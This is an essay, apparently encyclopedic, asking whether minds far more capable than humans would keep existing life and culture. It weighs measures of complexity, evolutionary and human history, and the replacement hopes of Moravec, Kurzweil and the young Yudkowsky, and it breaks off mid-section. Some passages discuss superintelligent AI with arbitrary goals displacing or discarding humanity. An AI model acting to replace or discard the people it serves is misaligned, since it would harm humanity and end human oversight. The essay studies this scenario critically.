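# Does Greater Intelligence Preserve What Already Exists, Including Human Culture?

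## Three claims about intelligence and complexity

Writers on artificial intelligence and the long-term future disagree about what would happen to existing things, including human beings and their culture, if minds far more capable than ours shaped the world. A common hope is that intelligence builds things, so more of it should bring more structure and variety. The worry is that what it builds would replace what already exists. For example, a river valley might today hold a forest, a town and a local dialect. If, some centuries later, it held machinery more intricate than anything now on Earth, the valley would have more structure even if no trace of the forest, town or dialect remained.

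In *The future of human evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considered scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every form of being that humans care about. He contrasted them with the popular view that evolution leads inexorably to life that is both more complex and more worthwhile. (Whether evolution even tends towards greater complexity is also disputed.) The popular view combines three claims that need separate evidence. The growth claim is that more intelligence produces more complexity, meaning more organised, non-random structure. The retention claim is that structures existing before the growth survive it. The value claim is that the resulting world contains much that is worth having.

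Growth does not always preserve what already exists. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) describe in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* how stars begin as mostly hydrogen and helium. Fusion in the larger ones makes carbon, magnesium and scores of other elements, and the violent events at the end of stars' lives yield the full periodic table, with some 2,000 isotopes. This greatly increases the variety of matter, but fusion consumes hydrogen, and the explosions that make many of the new elements also destroy the stars.

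Retention does not entail value either. A perfect archive of every book, recording and genome could survive in orbit around a dead planet, with nobody there. Adding growth would not change this. In a passage that Raemon (2022) quotes in the essay collection *Takeoff & Takeover*, Bostrom imagines a society more intricate than any today but without a single conscious being, "A Disneyland with no children." If that society held the archive, the growth and retention claims would both be true, but no one would benefit. Conversely, the value claim could be true and the retention claim false, because successors who kept nothing of ours might lead excellent lives. A separate argument, that value is fragile, addresses how much error in a mind's goals is compatible with the value claim.

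Intelligence here means the ability to model the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. The definition deliberately leaves out what those outcomes are, so a system that fills the world with paperclips, foreseeing obstacles and getting round them, counts as intelligent. The orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. It concerns which minds could exist, not which ones engineers will build, so someone can accept it and still expect the first superintelligences (AIs far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to be benign. But if the thesis is true, we cannot infer that a mind will want to keep forests and folk songs just because it is very capable. That conclusion needs a further argument, about the mind's goals or about some use it would find for the forests and songs.

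### What would count as more complexity

The growth claim means little without a way to measure complexity, and there is no agreed way. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, argue that complexity is a collection of features, such as disorder, feedback, nested structure and memory, so any single number captures only one aspect of it. The choice of measure matters here because the same change to the world can increase complexity by one of the best-known measures and reduce it by another.

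The simplest of them is Kolmogorov complexity. Write an object out as a string of bits, x. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed general-purpose computer U print exactly x and halt:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A million zeros have low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits, because in general no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. Random noise therefore scores highest. Most strings are close to random, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. By this measure, scrambling a library into random letters makes it more complex. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is best seen as a measure of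 randomness. If the growth claim were about Kolmogorov complexity, a mind could satisfy it by making things more random, for example by heating them.

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a repair called effective complexity, which splits the description of an object into its regularities and its accidents and counts only the regularities. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) gives the precise version. It treats the object x as one draw from an ensemble, a probability distribution over possible objects, that must meet two conditions. First, x must be a typical draw, with a probability not much below 2^(−H), where H is the ensemble's entropy. Second, the length of the program that describes the ensemble, plus H, must be at most slightly greater than K(x), so that the full description of x is almost as short as possible. The effective complexity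 of x is the length of the shortest description of any ensemble that meets both conditions.

For a string of coin tosses, the ensemble "all strings of this length, equally likely" meets both conditions and can be stated in one line, so noise has an effective complexity close to zero. Ay and colleagues prove this, and also that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length. A new grammar or a new body plan would count as a gain, but a second copy of either would add almost nothing. As Gell-Mann and Lloyd acknowledged, the measure's weakness is that the observer decides what counts as a regularity. An observer who treats the difference between two dialects as accidental will record no loss when one of them dies out.

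Bennett's own proposal, logical depth, measures running time instead of program length. An object's depth is the least time in which its shortest program, or one nearly as short, can produce it. The zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. The coin tosses are shallow too, since their shortest program is roughly "print the following", which also runs fast. Every concise explanation of a deep object requires a long computation, which Bennett reads as internal evidence of a long and eventful history. He also proves that no fast process can make a deep object from a shallow one, except with low probability, and calls this the "slow growth law".

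Depth can survive the loss of most of the system that carries it. In Bennett's example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient raises the flask's complexity greatly, but the billions of descendants that soon fill it add very little, because copying is easy. Losing all the bacteria but one would therefore reduce the complexity very little. In a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett points out that a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution, and that a small fragment of a large system can carry the depth of the whole. At the conference where he gave the earlier paper, Lloyd asked him whether the pull-tab of a beer can was as complex as the civilisation that produced it. Bennett answered that it depended on how much of the world's history the can had required. He also said "I don't know", then guessed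 that "not much depth is ever destroyed". This offers little reassurance, because it could be true even if very little survived. Pull-tabs scattered across the planet might be enough.

Functional information starts from what a thing does. Jack Szostak and coworkers introduced it for molecules, and *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) extends it to other systems. Choose a function and a level of performance, E. Find the fraction F(E) of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. Then

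I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

The chapter's worked example is a ten-letter message that must bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main and Maple Streets. Of the 26¹⁰ possible messages (about 141 trillion), perhaps 1,000 would work, including "FIREONMAIN". That gives about 37 bits (the chapter prints 36). A gain in bits means that the system now does something fewer arrangements could do.

Wong and colleagues propose as a law of nature that the functional information of a system will increase when many configurations of the system undergo selection for some function. Of the ideas here, this comes closest to a general claim of growth, but it also implies loss, because the same selection removes configurations that do not work. The amount of functional information depends on the function chosen. An enzyme has functional information for the reaction it speeds up and none, or almost none, for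 most others. A body of folk songs would have none if the function selected for were computation per unit of energy. Wong and colleagues reply that this dependence on context is not subjective, since one can specify the function and the environment objectively. That seems right, but specifying a function objectively does not establish that it is the one to care about. They also concede that the calculation is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems, so it is hard to see how anyone would test the law on a culture.

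The other measures are no easier to apply. Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth are uncomputable in general, and *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), a comparison of complexity measures, lists depth as difficult even to approximate. People who argue about the complexity of societies therefore use stand-ins, some of them poor. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) suggests that human society may be near its peak complexity, because a bell-shaped curve fits thirteen milestones from the domestication of fire to the internet. The fit deserves little weight because it mostly reflects how the milestones he chose are spaced in time. He assumes that every milestone is equally important, which makes the complexity added by each one the inverse of the time until the next.

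His general point that complexity can fall is better supported, and he illustrates it with an example from the physicist Sean Carroll. Cream resting on coffee is easy to describe, and so is the finished mixture, but the swirls in between are not. Entropy rises the whole time, while complexity rises and then falls. Bennett makes a similar point about his flask, which is shallow again once the bacteria have died and decayed to carbon dioxide and water. So the second law of thermodynamics does not guarantee the growth claim, which could turn out to be false.

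### Growth and retention as two numbers

Growth can be high even when retention is zero. Suppose a store of fixed size, mostly blank, holds 100 units of structure, and someone rewrites it so that it holds 300. Growth is the new amount of structure divided by the old, which is 3. Retention is the information that the old and new contents share, divided by the information in the old contents. One way to measure the shared information, from algorithmic information theory, is to add the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the old and new contents, then subtract the length of the shortest description of both together. If nothing carried over, describing both takes 400 units, so the shared information is 100 + 300 − 400 = 0, and retention is 0.

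| Units carried over | New units | Describing old and new together | Growth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 400 | 3 | 0 |
| 30 | 270 | 370 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 3 | 1 |

*An illustration with made-up quantities, not a measurement.*

The growth figure alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. Keeping all the old content would take up a third of the rewritten store here, and a hundredth after hundredfold growth. Lack of room therefore matters less as the store grows, but whoever rewrites it still needs a reason to keep any of the old content.

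The retention ratio is crude. It weights every unit equally, so 30 surviving units could be a town's poems or its parking records. It also doesn't measure whether anyone can use what survives. If a store holds an encrypted copy of the original, with the key elsewhere in the same store, its retention is 1 even if nobody ever finds the key.

### Forms of retention

A retention of 1 can describe very different kinds of survival. A language, for example, can survive as a stored record, in dictionaries and tapes, or as a kept specimen, such as one elderly speaker whom linguists visit. It can survive in a managed population, such as a village that still speaks it but where outsiders decide who lives there and what the school teaches. It can also survive as part of a living culture that directs itself, whose members argue in the language, borrow from their neighbours and sometimes stop using a word.

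*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* draws a similar contrast in biology between a fertilised egg, a living adult and a dead adult of the same species. All of them contain the genome. The dead adult still has the anatomy, but only the living one behaves. Bennett wanted a measure that counts a dead body, a book and a fossil as complex. That is sensible for explaining where organisation comes from, but as a test of whether anything has been kept, in the sense most people care about, it is far too easy to pass. Gell-Mann remarked in the discussion of Bennett's paper that development adds a large amount of partly random information between the DNA and the grown human being, so a person has much more individuality than a genome does. An archive of everyone's DNA would therefore leave out much of what makes each person an individual.

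People who say that humanity will be "preserved" often mean different things on this scale. Some would be satisfied with a complete archive of texts and genomes. Others mean a population that machines feed and protect, and many listeners will hear a promise that people will keep running their own affairs. The retention ratio does not determine which of these counts as preservation, and it can even give the wrong one a higher score. A sealed archive scores 1 for as long as it stays sealed, while a culture that directs itself may share little with its starting point after a thousand years because of choices its own members made.

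## What evolution and human expansion kept and what they replaced

The history of life is the longest record for testing the growth claim, though intelligence played little or no part in most of it. Life began more than three billion years ago as single cells, and the Earth now also has orchids, octopuses and people. Biologists have long taken this as a sign that evolution has a direction. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* traces the idea back to Lamarck and Darwin, and quotes the biologist Daniel McShea calling it "the conventional wisdom".

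*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* cites studies of the number of cell types, of differences along the backbone and of specialised body regions in crustaceans. These studies suggest only that the maximum complexity of organisms has risen over geological time. They don't establish whether the typical organism became more complex or why the maximum rose.

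### Complexity without intelligence

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the maximum complexity of life would rise even if evolution did not favour complexity. Life started close to the simplest form a self-sustaining cell can take, so the first lineages had room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. He ends up in the gutter without aiming for it, because the wall stops him going the other way.

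Suppose many lineages start at the wall, and in each period each one is equally likely to move one step away from it or one step back. After t periods, their average distance from the wall is about 0.8 times the square root of t, or roughly 8 steps after 100 periods and 80 after 10,000. The farthest lineage is much further out. But lineages are still most crowded next to the wall, which matches the living world, where bacteria remain the most common organisms.

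The minimum complexity of life hasn't risen along with the maximum, as it should have if something were pushing all of life towards complexity. Many lineages have become simpler. *Beyond the Second Law* estimates that for every complex multicellular organism, a dozen species have evolved to become simpler and live off it as parasites. Gould's argument doesn't exclude a real push within particular groups, since selection could favour complexity in some animals while the overall pattern still looked like random spreading. But a rising maximum alone is weak evidence of a drive. The argument also slightly favours retention, because complex forms that arise by random spreading need not displace simple ones.

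McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon went further in *Biology's First Law* (2010), claiming that complexity rises on average in any system with variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. By complexity they mean only how many kinds of part a thing has, or how much its parts differ. Their example is a new picket fence. The pickets all start out white and straight, but one gets a stain and another a chip, and after some years no two look alike. Similarly, when a gene is duplicated, the two copies mutate independently and become different.

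The claim is plausible partly because complexity here means only variation among parts. A weathered fence is more complex in this sense, but it is also a worse fence. Most random changes to a working organ do harm, so selection often holds variation back, and the tendency towards complexity alone can't predict what will happen in a given lineage. The tendency doesn't favour retention either, since the fence became more varied only because every picket lost its original state.

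*Mapping life's disparity* also describes a rival account, constructive neutral evolution, in which useless structures build up until working structures come to depend on them. An old part can therefore persist for a long time without doing anything valuable if removing it would break something else.

### The proposed law and its critics

Wong and colleagues propose a law that functional information increases wherever there is selection for a function. Its clearest support comes from small systems. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) describes how Jack Szostak made many short strands of RNA, selected those that bound to a chosen target molecule, mutated them and repeated the procedure. As the binding improved, fewer of the possible strands could have bound as well, so the functional information of the selected strands rose. Szostak and Robert Hazen,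 a mineralogist and one of the law's proposers, later found a similar rise, sometimes in sudden jumps, in computer programs that evolved to carry out calculations. The rise is unsurprising in both experiments because the researchers fixed the function in advance and kept selecting for it.

The law is hard to test outside the laboratory. Sara Walker, who has helped to develop a competing theory of complexity, told Quanta that she could not see what an experiment would look for or how anyone would control it. Hazen grants that nobody can calculate functional information even for a single living cell. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt, where engineers steer spacecraft even though nobody can calculate the asteroids' exact motions. The comparison makes the law seem easier to test than it is, because astronomers can check a predicted orbit with a telescope.

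Biologists have been harsher. The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch (2025) objects in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* to physicists, chemists and geologists who claim to have found principles of evolution that a century of biology missed. Root-Bernstein (2024) complains in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity* that the proposal ignores how common simple organisms are. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) agree in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that bacteria are extraordinarily successful, but argue that they look simple only when viewed one at a time, because most live in collectives that share nutrients and divide up functions. That is a fair point about bacteria, but it makes the law harder to refute, since its proposers can switch from the cell to the community whenever the cell fails to become more complex.

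Most important for the retention claim, Wong and colleagues concede in the original paper that functions under no selective pressure may stay constant or decline, and that a system can lose some functions while the functional information of the selected one increases. For example, microbes under pressure to copy themselves quickly can lose parts of their genomes. The reply to Root-Bernstein adds that its authors never claimed any objective moral value for functional information. Somebody could therefore accept the whole law and still have no reason to expect old functions to survive or new ones to be worth having.

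Wong and colleagues propose that configurations of matter tend to persist unless they can easily become part of something more stable. A mineral from deep in the Earth's mantle can remain on the surface for ages because nothing there readily converts it. On this view, an object's survival depends less on its merits than on whether anything around it can use its material.

Life also changes the conditions for everything else. Before cyanobacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the air held less than a hundred-thousandth of the oxygen it holds today. The added oxygen gave organisms a rich new source of energy, and Wong and colleagues treat this as a model case of rising complexity. But oxygen is also highly reactive, and it limited where some organisms could live. The microbes it poisons now survive in mud, guts and other places it doesn't reach.

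A theoretical result suggests that loss of this kind could be very general. *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (2016) shows that, under its assumptions, a system's complexity can grow without limit while statistical information about its past is lost. The statistical information shared by two stages of the process falls towards zero as the time between them lengthens. The paper allows that non-statistical information might survive. Life has kept some things for a very long time, since all cells still translate their genes with versions of the same machinery and very nearly the same code.

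### A forecast of decline after AI

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) forecasts that the complexity of the human system will decline after AI, which Modis counts as the fourteenth milestone since the domestication of fire. He collected 128 events from sources including Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, a Nobel laureate's list and 25 suggestions from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He grouped the events into clusters and, as in his later paper on societal complexity, took the complexity each cluster adds to be the inverse of the time until the next. He fits a bell-shaped curve to the first thirteen milestones and uses it to predict the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, another near 2090 and a third near the middle of the next century.

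Modis gives the milestone due in 2052 a value of 0.025, which is one divided by the 40 years he expects to pass before the next one. His prediction of falling complexity is therefore a prediction of longer gaps between events that people will regard as milestones. Each value is also, by definition, the amount of complexity that a milestone adds. If each milestone adds less than the one before, total complexity still rises, only more slowly. Modis gets a decline by treating the curve of additions as the curve of total complexity.

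Modis also doesn't estimate systematic errors, such as bias in choosing the list. He acknowledges that recent events crowd together partly because people remember them better. But he argues that the most important milestones would be remembered anyway, and that the fit depends mainly on the six most recent ones, which span too short a time for anyone to have forgotten an important event. This addresses the risk of forgetting older events, but not the risk of overrating recent ones. His earlier work dated the milestone he now identifies with AI to about 2033, ten years later than his current date. In his 2026 follow-up, he calls the method a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure.

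### Old units inside new wholes

The best case for retention comes from major evolutionary transitions, a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, lists the three features by which they recognise one: entities that used to reproduce independently join into a larger entity that reproduces only as a whole, they divide the work among themselves, and new ways of storing and passing on information arise to support the whole. Single cells became animals this way, and solitary insects became colonies with sterile workers. This kind of growth depends on the old units, which favours keeping them.

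Mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in complex cells, show what can happen to an organism that becomes part of a larger one. Their ancestor was a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another cell, probably between one and a half and two billion years ago. Its descendants are now so numerous that a single human liver cell can hold a thousand or more, but they have kept few of its genes. A free-living bacterium of that family typically has a few thousand genes, while the human mitochondrion has 37, only 13 of which code for proteins. If the ancestor had 3,000 protein-coding genes, the mitochondrion has kept less than 0.5 per cent of them.

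Some of the missing genes moved to the cell's nucleus and still work there, so that figure understates how much the lineage has kept. Many others disappeared. A working mitochondrion needs more than a thousand kinds of protein, and the cell makes nearly all of them from nuclear genes and ships them in. The cell also controls when mitochondria multiply and when they break down. Mitochondria can no longer live on their own. Among the forms of retention, this is closest to a managed population, and the cell manages it very tightly.

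Even that arrangement lasts only as long as the host needs it. Karnkowska and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, examined *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla. Its ancestors had mitochondria, but it has lost them. It gets energy in other ways. Mitochondria usually also assemble iron-sulphur clusters, which cells need, but *Monocercomonoides* apparently does this with machinery that its ancestors acquired from bacteria.

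Agüera y Arcas argues that AI is another major transition, a new partnership between people and machines. In his view, AI agents have no reason to take our food or compete for our mates, and they depend on people, wheat, cows and human culture even more than humans do. He adds that older forms of life can also survive outside such partnerships, as bacteria did after complex cells evolved and solitary insects did after social ones evolved.

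The evidence from his own list is more mixed. He says both the older and the newer forms still exist for the last five of the eight transitions that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry identified. He calls the first three speculative. These concern the origins of cells, chromosomes and the genetic code, and nobody has found a living population from before any of them. The eighth is the transition from primate societies to human societies with language. Chimpanzees and gorillas, which never made that transition, survive, but every other human species is extinct.

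AI also doesn't yet show the first feature, since people can have children without it and can use it without joining a larger reproducing unit. Agüera y Arcas could answer that such dependence builds up gradually. He gives the good example of city-dwellers, who he says can't survive alone any more than a cell from your body could. He accepts that this makes them vulnerable, because a pulse that destroyed electronic equipment would kill vast numbers of them but barely affect the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who get their food from the forest.

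The argument is weakest on how long machines would go on needing us. The mitochondrion was protected because its host had no substitute for it. Agüera y Arcas expects AI to become capable of any kind of information work and, with robot bodies, an enormous range of physical work. If he is right, AI will need humans less as it improves, and our position will start to look more like that of the mitochondria that the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lost. He also makes clear that being useful to a larger system can be bad for those who are useful, remarking that nobody thinks of battery chickens as big winners just because there are a lot of them.

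### What human expansion replaced

Humans are the only species known to have come to dominate the planet mainly by out-thinking the others. The first large losses were among big animals. Svenning and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, review the fossil record of the past 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eater that weighed a tonne or more, 11 remain. They attribute the losses more to people than to climate, because the losses follow human arrival around the world, fall most heavily on the largest animals, and did not occur on this scale during earlier climate swings that were just as severe. Some researchers still attribute more of the losses to climate, especially where dated fossils are scarce.

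Other kinds of human disappeared too, including Neanderthals around 40,000 years ago, for reasons that remain uncertain. But Neanderthals had already had children with our ancestors, and living people whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherited roughly 2 per cent of their DNA from them. Different people carry different fragments, so a population holds more of the Neanderthal genome than any one member does. In *Resurrecting Surviving Neandertal Lineages from Modern Human Genomes*, Vernot and Akey (2014) searched the genomes of 665 Europeans and East Asians for stretches that matched the Neanderthal genome and were too different from other modern human DNA to have arisen recently. Together, these stretches covered about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome. But no one can recognise any trace of whatever languages, songs or stories Neanderthals had.

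*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans make up 36 per cent of mammal biomass, livestock 60 per cent and wild mammals 4 per cent. It combined hundreds of published estimates into a census of all life by weight of carbon. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) improved the estimate for wild mammals. It gathered population counts for several hundred species and used them to train a statistical model, which estimated the biomass of the thousands of land species that nobody has counted.

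| Mammals | Living weight (million tonnes) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | 58% |
| Humans | 390 | 36% |
| Wild, marine | 40 | 4% |
| Wild, land | 20 | 2% |

*Estimates from Greenspoon and colleagues; shares calculated from them.*

The estimate for wild land mammals is uncertain, ranging from 13 to 38 million tonnes, but even the upper end is far below the biomass of cattle. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that since before the great extinctions, the biomass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold, while that of all mammals, including people and livestock, has risen about fourfold. Tracking only the total would therefore miss the decline in wild mammals.

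Elhacham and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, made a similar comparison for objects. They weighed the concrete, gravel, brick, asphalt, metal, plastic and other solid material in everything people have built and still use against the dry mass of all living things. The human-made total was about 3 per cent of biomass in 1900 and had lately been doubling about every twenty years. The two were equal, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. Including the water in living things moves the date to the 2030s. Mass is a poor measure of complexity, since a motorway embankment is heavy but has little structure. But cities and microchips perform functions that nothing on Earth performed before, so the growth claim looks sound for the human period on any measure that counts function, although the retention claim does worst in that same period.

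Human culture has lost variety as well. Bromham and colleagues (2022), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, analysed 6,511 languages against 51 possible influences, from climate to land use and education policy. About half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are endangered. Contact with neighbouring languages did not by itself predict endangerment, but denser roads did, perhaps because they link villages to towns, and so did more years of schooling. These are correlations, and the schooling result may reflect lessons held in a national language. The study then used the ages of each language's remaining speakers to project future losses. Without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, and more than 1,500 languages could no longer be spoken by the end of the century. The projection predates the wide use of chatbots,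 which may speed or slow the loss.

### How a capable people can lose skills

A group can also lose knowledge without being conquered. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much smaller toolkit than their mainland neighbours. Archaeology shows that their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but later gave up both. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) without assuming that Tasmanians were less intelligent than other people.

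In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Copying is hard, so the typical learner falls short of the master by an amount α. Learners also vary, by an amount β, and now and then one of them surpasses the master by luck or insight. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners, and with a particular bell-like distribution of outcomes that has a long upper tail, skill changes on average in each generation by

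Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, at N = e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly easy craft with α/β of 7, that is about 600 people. For a harder one with α/β of 9, it is about 4,500, more than many estimates of the whole Tasmanian population. In a population between these sizes, the easier craft survives while the harder one decays, even though every individual learns as well as before.

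The model's fit to Tasmania is disputed. Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that hunter-gatherers' toolkits vary with environmental risk, not population size, so the Tasmanians may simply have had the tools they needed. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues questioned the assumption that people everywhere seek out the best practitioner, since children in many societies learn mostly from their parents. They also found the archaeological evidence unconvincing. Giving up fish might have been sensible if seals and shellfish provided more fat for less effort.

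Much of this criticism concerns whether population size explains the Tasmanian case. It is harder to deny that a skill needs enough people practising and teaching it, so a culture can be lost through neglect. A society that kept its records but had only a few hundred people left to learn from one another could lose many of its skills.

### What people have chosen to keep

Governments and communities had also placed 17.6 per cent of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4 per cent of its ocean under some form of protection, according to the *Protected Planet Report 2024*. Designating an area as protected may do little to conserve it, so studies that compare places or periods with and without conservation measures are better evidence of what conservation achieves. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) pooled 186 such studies and found that the measures improved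 biodiversity or at least slowed its decline in about two thirds of cases.

Conservation has also prevented extinctions. Bolam and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, gave experts the evidence on the most threatened species and asked them to judge what would have happened to each without help. They estimated that conservation had saved between 28 and 48 bird and mammal species since 1993, compared with 15 known or suspected losses. Nobody can observe what would have happened without conservation, but for some species there is little doubt. The European bison was down to 54 captive animals in the 1920s, all descended from 12 founders, and thousands now roam free.

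People have sometimes brought a culture back from its records. By the later twentieth century, Myaamia, the language of the Miami people of North America, had no fluent speakers. The linguist David Costa reconstructed its grammar from documents, some of them by Jesuit missionaries, and Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, learned the language and raised his children in it. The revival depended on both the documents and a living community that wanted the language back.

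Leaving a self-directing culture alone is the rarest kind of retention. Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been not to force contact on isolated peoples, and India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have driven off visitors for generations. The campaigning group Survival International counted 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in 2025. It warned that loggers, miners and others threaten most of them, and that half could be gone within a decade. These peoples survive partly because states restrain themselves and partly because their land has been remote and hard to exploit, much as one would expect from Wong and colleagues' principle of persistence.

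Some writers think minds become more restrained as they grow more complex. In an essay on the website Centauri Dreams, the futurist John Smart says that life is immortal as a network and that advanced networks become more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex. He admits that little science today can prove or disprove such beliefs. Even an immortal network would not necessarily preserve the species within it, since life as a whole easily survived the loss of the mammoths.

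Conservation needs intelligence, because people have to notice a species' decline and work out the cause before they can set out to save it. But the settlers who hunted New Zealand's giant moas to extinction about six centuries ago had the same kind of brain as the biologists who have increased the number of kakapo, a flightless parrot also native to New Zealand, from 51 in 1995 to more than 200. The two groups differ in knowledge, wealth and values, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most.

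In both whaling and the eradication of smallpox, intelligence gave people the means, and what they cared about determined how they used them. In the twentieth century the most scientifically advanced nations killed nearly three million whales, and better engines and harpoons made the killing faster. The moratorium of the 1980s came after stocks had collapsed and campaigners had persuaded much of the public that whales were worth keeping. Smallpox is the clearer case, because doctors who understood the virus well enough to wipe it out in the wild by 1980 did so deliberately, valuing the lives it took. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold samples for research.

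Human restraint towards other species has grown out of particular concerns, including beauty, national pride, sympathy for animals with faces and guilt over past destruction. This is a problem for any argument that uses human conduct to predict that of a more capable mind, which may not share them. Elon Musk's comparison of our future position to that of chimpanzees is one such argument. We have only one species to study, so nobody can show that a different kind of intelligence would lack these concerns. But even humans apply them selectively. When biologists took the last wild California condors into captivity in the 1980s, they treated the birds for parasites, and a species of louse that lived only on condors appears to have died out.

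## 1988 to 2008: the hope that greater minds would carry on what matters, and the first doubts

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to replace humanity and thought that very little would have to be lost when they did. His book *Mind Children* (1988) forecasts a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural ...". He calls the machines our "artificial progeny" because, like children, they would inherit human culture, outgrow their makers and seek their own fortunes.

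Moravec borrowed the mechanism from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. On this theory, the crystals came to use carbon compounds as aids, until the compounds could reproduce without the clay and replaced it. Moravec thought culture was about to do the same to genes. Culture has always needed human brains to carry it, but machines that could learn, design and build their own successors could carry it without people. To estimate when this would happen, he plotted the growth of computing power and compared it with an estimate of the brain's, as Blair notes in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He put the brain at about ten trillion calculations a second and expected personal computers to match it by about 2030.

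Nobody has established that Cairns-Smith was right. If he was, the clay crystals left no known trace of their patterns in living cells, which makes them an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to be remembered.

Moravec expected better for us because he thought the machines would benefit from remembering almost everything about their makers. People could also join the machines by moving their minds into computers. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to imitate it. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and the program, and when the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec held that a person is a pattern, so he thought the patient would survive. Critics reply that the surgeon slowly kills the patient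 while building a copy.

Even Moravec expected this kind of survival to be temporary. He wrote that transferred minds would have to keep discarding parts of themselves to match their competitors, until nothing of the original was left. According to *The Extropian Creed*, he told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". In *Robot* (1999), he proposed that humans live in retirement on taxes from robot-run companies, an arrangement that would work only as long as the robots kept paying.

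Moravec uses trends in computing to argue for the growth claim. On retention, he gives reasons to think machines could preserve human culture, but he mostly assumes they would keep wanting to. He bases the value claim on the comparison with children. People are usually glad for their children to outlive them, but children share their parents' basic emotions from birth, while a robot would share only what somebody managed to build into it or teach it.

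### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil hoped to avoid a handover altogether. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Each epoch produces the tools for the next, so the pace quickens. He argues that "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose, increases along the way. He accepts that a simpler design can have more order than a complicated one, so his version of the growth claim is closest to functional information. It raises the same question of whose purpose counts. His chart of accelerating milestones draws partly on lists that Modis compiled, and like Modis's curve it depends heavily on which events are included.

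Kurzweil expected people to add machine intelligence to their own brains in small steps, each leaving the person intact. He also expected the machine part to become far larger than the biological part. If it began at 1 per cent of the brain's capacity and doubled every year, it would overtake the brain in the seventh year and be about 10,000 times as large after twenty years. The brain might remain, but the behaviour of the whole would depend mostly on the goals of the added part.

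Kurzweil therefore argues at length for growth and treats retention as a consequence of merging. He also says that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, creativity, beauty and love. Bostrom had attacked this popular view a year before the book appeared, and Kurzweil's charts of processor speed don't support it.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, held one of the most optimistic versions of the value claim and then gave it up. At 17, he wrote *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list for technological optimists called the Extropians. In it he announced an essay with an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The Singularity was the point at which minds smarter than ours would take control of events. In his *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role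 was to become its successors or to create them.

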